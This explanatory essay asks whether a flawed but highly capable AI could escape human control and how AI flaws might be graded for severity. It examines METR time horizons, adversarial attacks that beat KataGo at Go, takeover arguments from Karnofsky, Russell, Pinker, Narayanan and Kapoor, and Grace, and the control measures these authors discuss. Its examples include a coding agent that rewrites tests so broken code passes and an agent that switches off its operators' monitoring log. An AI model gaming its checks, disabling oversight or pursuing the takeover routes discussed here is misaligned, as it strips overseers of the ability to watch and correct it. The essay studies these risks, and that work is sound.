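# Whether a flawed but highly capable AI could threaten human control, and how to grade the severity of AI flaws

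## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Loss of control, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ on whether people could later regain that ability. The worry is usually about systems more capable than any person, but the AI systems on sale in 2026 outperform specialists at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. One question is whether such a system could take control from people despite its flaws. Another is how to grade the flaws so that engineers and regulators know which to fix first.

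The question became more urgent for some researchers in late 2026. That November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several of their warnings. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expects that if AI systems come to drive the improvement of AI, the systems that eventually result will be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The article added that many premises of such arguments remain in dispute, and that most people who share the worry think the extreme dangers are a few years away, not a few months. Some of the dispute is about evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic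 redacted the most important data from their report.

### What a time horizon measures

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of a system that is both capable and unreliable. It is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Further training turns such a program into an assistant or, once it has tools, into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart of how long a task AI agents can manage, added the model in May 2026 with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was far shorter, at just over three hours according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* and four hours according to the commentator Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026).

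Both figures measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times independently, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. A horizon of 16 hours therefore refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

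If $t$ is the length of a task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Solving for the task length that goes with a success rate $p$ gives the formula in a March note on modeling assumptions by METR (2026):

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter. If Mythos's horizons are 16 and 3 hours, $\beta$ is about 0.83, and the same curve puts 90% success at tasks of a little over an hour and 99% success at tasks of about four minutes. These numbers are rough. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so 16 is a floor. It also declines to publish 99% horizons. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that a few broken or unfair tasks could hold every model's score at 98%, which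 would make every 99% horizon zero.

Still, the arithmetic gives an idea of how much shorter a task must be for Mythos to complete it more reliably. A user who accepts even odds of success can give Mythos a two-day job, but one who needs it to succeed four times in five can give it only a morning's work.

An AI that succeeds half the time across a set of tasks may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent randomness in the horizon therefore comes from which task the agent gets, and a user with enough experience could learn which tasks not to give it.

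*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of newer public models on a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work week is presumably a 50% horizon, the level METR usually puts first, and the claim would be much stronger if it were an 80% horizon.

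Time horizons are much shorter on real work. From charts that OpenAI and Google have published about agents inside their own companies, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, the second after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to a project, and they take longer than someone who knows it, by up to ten times on an estimate that Naam mentions. The messiness of ordinary work probably explains much of the rest. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring covered the whole piece of work rather than only what a program can check. Naam's multiples are one commentator's reconstruction and could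 easily change. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the company's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That rate is rising fast but is still low compared with a horizon of a work week.

### Uneven capability

Researchers call this mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, collects examples in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The best known comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to easy arithmetic problems. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, and the problem asks how many he has. The added remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller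 than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but every model in the study did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals.

Mitchell also describes language models that answer a question in one wording but fail on an equivalent one, write confident summaries of books that do not exist, and give out forbidden information when a user phrases the request cleverly. In an older case, a 2018 program classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler and the program treated the ruler as a sign of cancer.

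It is unclear how many of these examples still hold for the newest models. Mitchell writes that such failures have persisted as the systems progressed, but the Apple result dates from 2025 and the skin classifier is a much older kind of program, so neither shows whether GPT-6 Astra would miscount the kiwis. Evidence from November 2026 supports two of her broader complaints, about inconsistency and about tasks unlike those in training.

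IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports an example of inconsistency from OpenAI's results on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. Astra's newest version, GPT-6.2, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts, so it made at least one error on the other 37.5%. If every question were equally hard, a model that was right on 91% of its attempts would produce this result.

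The other weakness is in work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The likely reason is that companies train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

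AI performance can vary widely even within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which breaks down the work of the company's own researchers, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar adds that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. The best model in one field may also trail in another. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and also calculates a score for each field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

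Mitchell's most useful point for the question of control is that human skills come in bundles. Someone who cannot add up fruit probably cannot break into a bank's network either, and people get used to reasoning this way about each other. The inference fails for AI systems, so a foolish mistake is weak evidence that a system is harmless. A brilliant proof is likewise weak evidence that a system could run a company, and even weaker evidence that it could overpower one.

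### Flaws, capability, power and severity

A *flaw* is a property of an AI system that makes it fail to behave as its makers, users or the public may reasonably require. A résumé filter that marks down applicants from one district has a flaw even if it has not yet rejected anyone. The definition is wide because the three groups can want different things. For example, a video feed that keeps teenagers awake until four in the morning may still suit its maker.

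AI can cause harm without having a flaw. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, where people use AI to do harm; misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what people intended; and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through economies and institutions. A misused system may work exactly as its designers meant. But misuse can also exploit a flaw, as when a clever phrasing gets a model to comply with dangerous requests that its makers trained it to refuse.

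Two kinds of flaw matter most here. A system has a *bias-type flaw* when it performs the intended task but judges or treats cases in a skewed way, as the résumé filter does. It has a *goal-level flaw* when it competently pursues something other than what people intended, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes.

*Capability* is what a system can do at its best on each task. When METR measures capability, it first adjusts the tools around a model so that accidental failures do not count against the model. A model that can find a security hole in a bank's software has that capability whether or not anyone has asked it to look.

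*Power* is the ability to change the world as one chooses, and it needs access, resources and permissions as well as capability. The same model would have very little power over the bank if it ran on a computer with no network connection. Even a mediocre trading program has considerable power if it has authority over a large account.

*Human control* is people's ability to reliably direct, correct and shut down a system. The operators of a delivery robot have it if the robot stops whenever they press the stop button, even if that makes a parcel late.

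*Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, and *risk* combines severity with likelihood. A fault that blacks out a city is equally severe whether it happens once a year or once a century, but the yearly fault is the greater risk. Grey and Segerie distinguish three levels of severity. Individual and local harms, in which they include unfair hiring and lending algorithms, stay within particular groups or places. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of humanity but allow recovery. Existential harms, such as permanent human disempowerment, do not allow recovery. These levels are usable but loosely defined. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, yet the same passage also includes catastrophic risks that affect "millions", and its local harms reach only hundreds of thousands.

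### Why the ranking depends on the question of control

People draw opposite conclusions from flaws in capable AI systems. Some find them reassuring, because an unreliable system seems unlikely to take control from humans. A plan of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success and no second try, succeeds about 11% of the time. Others argue that capability makes flaws more dangerous, because a system that pursues the wrong goal does more harm if it pursues it well. A third possibility is that most flaws have no bearing on control, and that a system that invents book titles, for example, is neither safer nor more threatening for it.

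How anyone should rank flaws depends on which of these is right. Suppose a regulator has two reports, one about a hiring filter that wrongly rejects 50,000 people a year, and the other about an agent that switched off the log its operators used to watch it during a test, but harmed no one. If systems with flaws cannot escape human control, the worst the agent's flaw can do is perhaps damage a server or ruin an experiment, and the filter plainly comes first. If they can, the agent's flaw could in the worst case cause harm that nobody could repair, and the lack of victims so far is little evidence of how severe the flaw is. Grey and Segerie note that some researchers prioritize unlikely but extreme harms alongside present ones because the extreme harms would be irreversible, and that people disagree about the balance.

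Grading the severity of AI flaws depends only partly on whether a flawed AI could take control. A regulator can compare two biased hiring filters without any view on AI takeover, by counting the people each one affects and asking what they lost. The regulator needs an answer about control only when grading such a filter on the same scale as the agent that switched off its log. The argument that a flawed system could take control has five premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

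## Why a system with flaws can still outperform people

The premises are these:

1. Capability is uneven, so a system that is weak at some tasks can still be very strong at others.
2. Whoever does better at the tasks that decide a contest wins it, and doing better does not require freedom from error.
3. A system can turn capability into power.
4. The system's errors neither stop it nor alert people in time.
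5. At least one of its flaws sets it against human control or causes harm that people cannot stop.

The argument depends on all five. The first two answer the common objection that such an unreliable system could never beat people at anything important. They are also the easiest to test, because researchers have run closely related experiments in the game of Go.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

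In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

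Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it. This adversary began with random play and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need access to its weights. The adversary would have learned very little from losing every game, so they first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it up to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

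The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the whole attack against the patched program.

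The second adversary found a much deeper flaw. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

At 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

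The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, so its wins against KataGo, a program that beats professionals, must come from a specific weakness in KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's game records and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would virtually never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other strong programs.

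### What the repairs achieved

KataGo's developer began repairing the flaw in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with a ring under attack. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation on the same trick.

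Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the developer's repair on later networks and tried two of their own. In one, they alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training an adversary against the result. In the other, they changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, and this seemed a plausible reason for misjudging a large ring. The researchers trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. No repair held against an adversary trained to beat it:

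| Version of the program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
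| KataGo May 2024, trained on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the second team, and the figures for 2022 and May 2023 come from the first team. The percentages do not form a trend, because each adversary had its own training and some trained for longer than others. But each time KataGo trained against an attack, the training dealt with that attack and left the program open to a variation on it. People find the variations hard to tell apart and about equally easy to defend against.

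Still, the repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack on the unrepaired program had held up much better against deeper search.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why the flaw is so hard to remove. Fights over rings vary enormously, depending on the size of the ring, the empty space inside it, and whether the stones it surrounds are safe, among other things. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but they come up often enough when the program plays itself for it to learn them decently. Rings are rare in those games, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting weaknesses and keeps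 exploiting them, so fixing those leaves the others in place.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take one back, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to the developer, the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes, even in the few positions where the rule decides the game.

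The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, which leaves open whether the flaw persists in 2026. KataGo is undoubtedly strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that it lost a three-game match 2–1 in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. Shin chose the head start because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so KataGo's lead over the best player is probably smaller than they believed. Shin was not confident that he could repeat the result.

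The Go experiments support the first premise about as strongly as evidence from one game can. A program can have a flaw so serious that a person can exploit it even after giving the program nine extra stones, and still be better than everyone alive at Go as people normally play it. The flaw does little damage because ordinary opponents do not steer the game toward large rings. KataGo came out in 2019 and many amateurs and professionals used it, yet as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before 2022. Shin noticed a similar but smaller weakness, that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. This does little harm in even games, because KataGo is rarely behind, but its opponent's head start put it behind from the first move.

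The experiments also give people some reason for hope, because a flaw like this can make an otherwise hopeless contest easy to win. To find it, the researchers needed a frozen copy of KataGo, a great deal of computing power and as many practice games as they wanted. A company that trains an AI system has even better access, since it also has the network's internal numbers. But a weakness found in the laboratory helps people later only if the system still has it, and in a struggle over control they may not be able to fail many times before finding one that works.

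The Go example doesn't show whether a flaw would turn a system against people. KataGo's blind spot makes it worse at winning, the goal its makers intended, but doesn't make it pursue a different goal.

### Errors, retries and large numbers

The second premise concerns how much error a winner can afford. The earlier ten-step plan, with its 80% chance of success at each step, usually fails because it allows no second try. Retries change this dramatically. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the system can make up to $k$ attempts at each step, the chance of completing all ten steps is

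$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^{10}$$

When $p$ is 0.8, a second attempt at each step raises the chance of completing the plan from 11% to 66%, and a third raises it to 92%. The formula assumes that the system can tell when it has failed, that a failure does no lasting damage to the plan, and that attempts are independent. The last assumption is often false. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and retrying does not help with such tasks.

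A system can also make up for errors by running many copies of itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets aside whether they would want to. His example is a system that can do more or less anything a remote worker can do at a computer.

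Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the computing power used for training could run

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}\approx 3.2\times 10^{8}$$

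copies for a year, or about 320 million. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could do research on running more copies with the same hardware.

The result depends heavily on how much computation is assumed for training the model and for running each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using that estimate without changing the training figure would cut the number of copies to about 32 million, though he notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a higher number than his own. The calculation also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data between chips, which could limit the number of copies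 before arithmetic does.

Anthropic's figure for agents running at once was roughly 30,000 in September 2026, about a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's, though his figure is for how many the hardware could run. Amodei, the company's chief executive, expects the gap to narrow quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a future system whose training hardware could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and says that this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people, at least on tasks that involve no waiting. Amodei adds that slow responses from other software or the physical world may hold them back.

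Karnofsky's argument is convincing for the system he describes, but that system can do anything a remote worker can do, which assumes that the large gaps in AI abilities have disappeared. Thirty thousand agents that were brilliant at mathematics but poor at designing experiments could not do the work of a research institute.

Copies also share their blind spots. People make different mistakes, so one will often notice what another has missed, but a million copies of KataGo would all lose to the same cyclic attack. Running more copies therefore helps a great deal with tasks that the system sometimes gets right, but very little with tasks that it always gets wrong. An opponent who finds a trick that works on one copy can probably use it on the rest. The copies could compensate by working with people or other AI systems that make different errors, but they would then depend on outside cooperation.

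People would also have AI systems of their own, so a hostile system should be compared with people and their AIs together. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the objection that rival AIs would keep each other in check. He replies that this would not help if AIs collectively had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them, because the outcome would then depend only on how the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true, but those conditions are a lot to assume. A single flawed system facing both people and other AIs is in a much weaker position than a united population of AIs, and systems from different companies may have different flaws.

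### How far the comparison with other species goes

People forget things, misjudge risks and fall for simple tricks, yet they dominate every other large animal, so a species can be dominant without being free from error. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* against the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

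The example refutes the claim that a system must be better than people at everything before it can dominate them, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects that natural selection, a competitive process, gave people the urge to dominate rivals and collect resources along with the ability to reason. He sees no law that requires intelligence to come with such urges.

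The comparison is also weak because chimpanzees did not design people, test them before release or control their power supply, and they could not study people for blind spots. The Go researchers did study KataGo for blind spots, and in that respect people who face a dangerous AI are more like the researchers than the chimpanzees. How much this advantage helps depends on whether people look for the blind spots in time.

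### Whether a clever system would misunderstand what people want

Pinker also objects to the traditional worry that a flawed AI will carry out an instruction too literally. In one such story, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody mentioned the town. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its owners meant. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence itself, so engineers could not build an extremely intelligent system and forget to include these abilities.

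The objection is stronger if limited to the skills a takeover would need. To outwit people who are resisting, a system has to predict what they will notice, believe and do next. A system with that skill would also see that the dam's owners do not want to drown the town. One that missed this would probably also fail to foresee that they would try to switch it off. On this view, a system's capabilities can be uneven in many ways, but it cannot be good at defeating people if it is very bad at understanding them.

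Russell's best reply to this objection comes from his response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had claimed that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell accepts that the machine may understand them. But if the people who set its goal left out something they value, the goal gives the machine no reason to preserve that thing. The machine can know that it is doing harm and continue, because the harm is "none of [its] concern".

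This reply rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Russell does answer Pinker by name on two other points. Pinker trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to keep AI safe. Russell responds that this culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, and that it did not prevent Chernobyl or Fukushima. Pinker also doubts that machines would want to take over. Russell answers that nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because a machine cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off.

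Pinker's objection works against the story of the dam, at least if the machine is also supposed to outwit everyone who tries to stop it, because a system that capable would know what its owners meant. The objection is weaker against a system that can do damage without understanding people well, for instance by breaking into computers faster than anyone can respond. Pinker himself describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems. If he is right, a machine could be able to break into computers without being able to work out what people intend.

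His point about testing is also less reassuring than it sounds. Players and analysts effectively tested KataGo by relying on it for three years, but its worst flaw went unnoticed until somebody trained a program to find it.

Russell shows that a system can understand people's wishes without following them, so a machine could be both brilliant and harmful without contradiction. He does not show that such a machine is likely. His conclusion follows almost by definition from his assumption that the system pursues a fixed objective with something important missing from it. Companies train current language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. This training might give a model both the intended goal and an understanding of it, only the understanding, or no stable goal at all. Which of these happens is an empirical question that neither Pinker nor Russell could have settled in 2019.

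For the fifth premise, then, the flaw to worry about in a very capable system is more likely to be a goal people did not intend than a misunderstanding. Pinker also objects that even a system with such a goal would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

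## When capability becomes power over people

The third premise, that a system can turn capability into power, is true only if AI systems can escape their dependence on people. A brain in a vat, however clever, depends on other people for everything it does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that people can keep AI systems dependent on them. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but did so over decades and remained tools. Their case does not depend on a limit to AI capabilities, which they accept will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

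### The case that people keep the power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people's power comes from their knowledge and tools rather than their brains, and that AI will be one of those tools. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

On this view, people lose control only if a system gains power from its growing capability and then uses that power in ways they cannot stop. Researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, mostly doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power. They work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend, so that its power does no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

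They think slow adoption will help, because organizations are cautious where mistakes would have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the transformer networks behind current language models. Similar caution slowed self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers could expand practice on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours. The market also rewarded caution in self-driving cars. Waymo, which was known for caution, did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after it lost its license.

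Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control a system without being sure of its goals. Engineers already do this with other software by giving it only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, monitoring it for unusual behavior, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. A simpler and more reliable AI can also check a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring a person to approve every action would work well, because the person either starts approving everything or loses business to a competitor who skips the check.

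These controls would be much weaker against a system that could talk its operators into removing them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. In one study they discuss, an AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so success would not show that the AI could get an engineer to hand over a password.

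The essay's evidence about adoption is weaker than it looks. One example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why organizations are wary of complex models, but the hospitals were already using the tool. Their example of good regulation has the same problem. Regulators added circuit breakers to stock trading only after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. In both cases, people gave an unreliable system authority before they found its faults, which is acceptable only if they can still step in.

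The paper itself cites social media as a case where neither the market nor regulators acted in time, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. It also leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry might make armed forces less cautious than hospitals.

### What the authors added in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect jobs gradually because organizations adopt it slowly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they clarified that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new AI model without waiting for an organization to adopt it. Their optimism about attacks depends instead on AI helping defenders more than attackers. They point out that for years software has found security holes at a scale no human could match, and that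 defenders gained from it because they had better access to their own systems. But they do not expect the next transition to be smooth, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

They were writing about human attackers, but the point also applies to an AI system that acts against its operators. A hospital's caution about adopting a system does not protect it if the system can break into its network. The hospital's safety then depends on how well the network is defended, and the original essay's evidence about slow adoption is irrelevant.

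Their overall view has changed little. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit to study what holds those effects back. They describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses. The most neglected part, in their view, is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

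### Whether intelligence is enough

Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, doubts that greater intelligence brings much power by itself. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what generations of people discovered and from the institutions that let him buy the results. On this argument, we should not expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

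If power comes from taking part in society, it also depends on whether society lets an AI system own property, earn wages or hold office. A system that does brilliant work for a company may enrich the company without gaining anything itself. Among people, intelligence seems to bring only a modest advantage. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

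She adds that people may be able to match autonomous systems by using AI as a tool. An AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. Autonomous systems would keep some advantage in tasks that require many quick decisions, just as someone who can multiply in their head uses arithmetic more often than someone who needs a calculator. For a single large decision, the time it takes to use a tool hardly matters. If a person with tools does about as well as an autonomous system, employers have good reason to prefer the person, whose motives they understand better.

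Grace also points out that the usual argument that AI would take over would apply to corporations. They can do far more than any individual, they pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they seek power, yet people keep them more or less under control. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would lose much of that check.

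Grace's arguments work best against a single system that is only somewhat smarter than a person, and are less convincing against the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky imagines, which would be a society of their own. She suspects that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, so the collective nature of human success could favor them. Her point about tools also has a gap, because she grants that autonomous systems could have a substantial advantage in fast-changing strategic situations, and a struggle over control could easily be one. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

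### Access before reliability

Critics doubt that people will be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in their essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. A company can profit from an unreliable system if the successes earn more than the failures cost it, and some of the losses may fall on other people. OpenAI already uses agents in its own research even though, by its own count, they finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention. This is rational while people check the work, but checking is slow, so there is constant pressure to do less of it.

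Individuals can be even less careful than companies. Krebs on Security (2026) described how an intruder could take over a user's AI agent through a poorly secured server and get every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages and files. A cursory search found hundreds of such servers exposed online. This is good evidence that people don't generally wait for proof of reliability before giving an AI agent broad access to their accounts, but it comes from private users and is only weak evidence about hospitals or power companies.

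Some routes to power also need little physical access. Software is the clearest case, because a system that can write and run code can affect any computer it can reach. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had been inside its infrastructure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Persuasion needs only a conversation. Research varies by field. Testing a drug takes patients and time, while much AI research happens entirely on computers, though someone still has to provide expensive hardware. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their work, lists an August 2026 essay that found, based on two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

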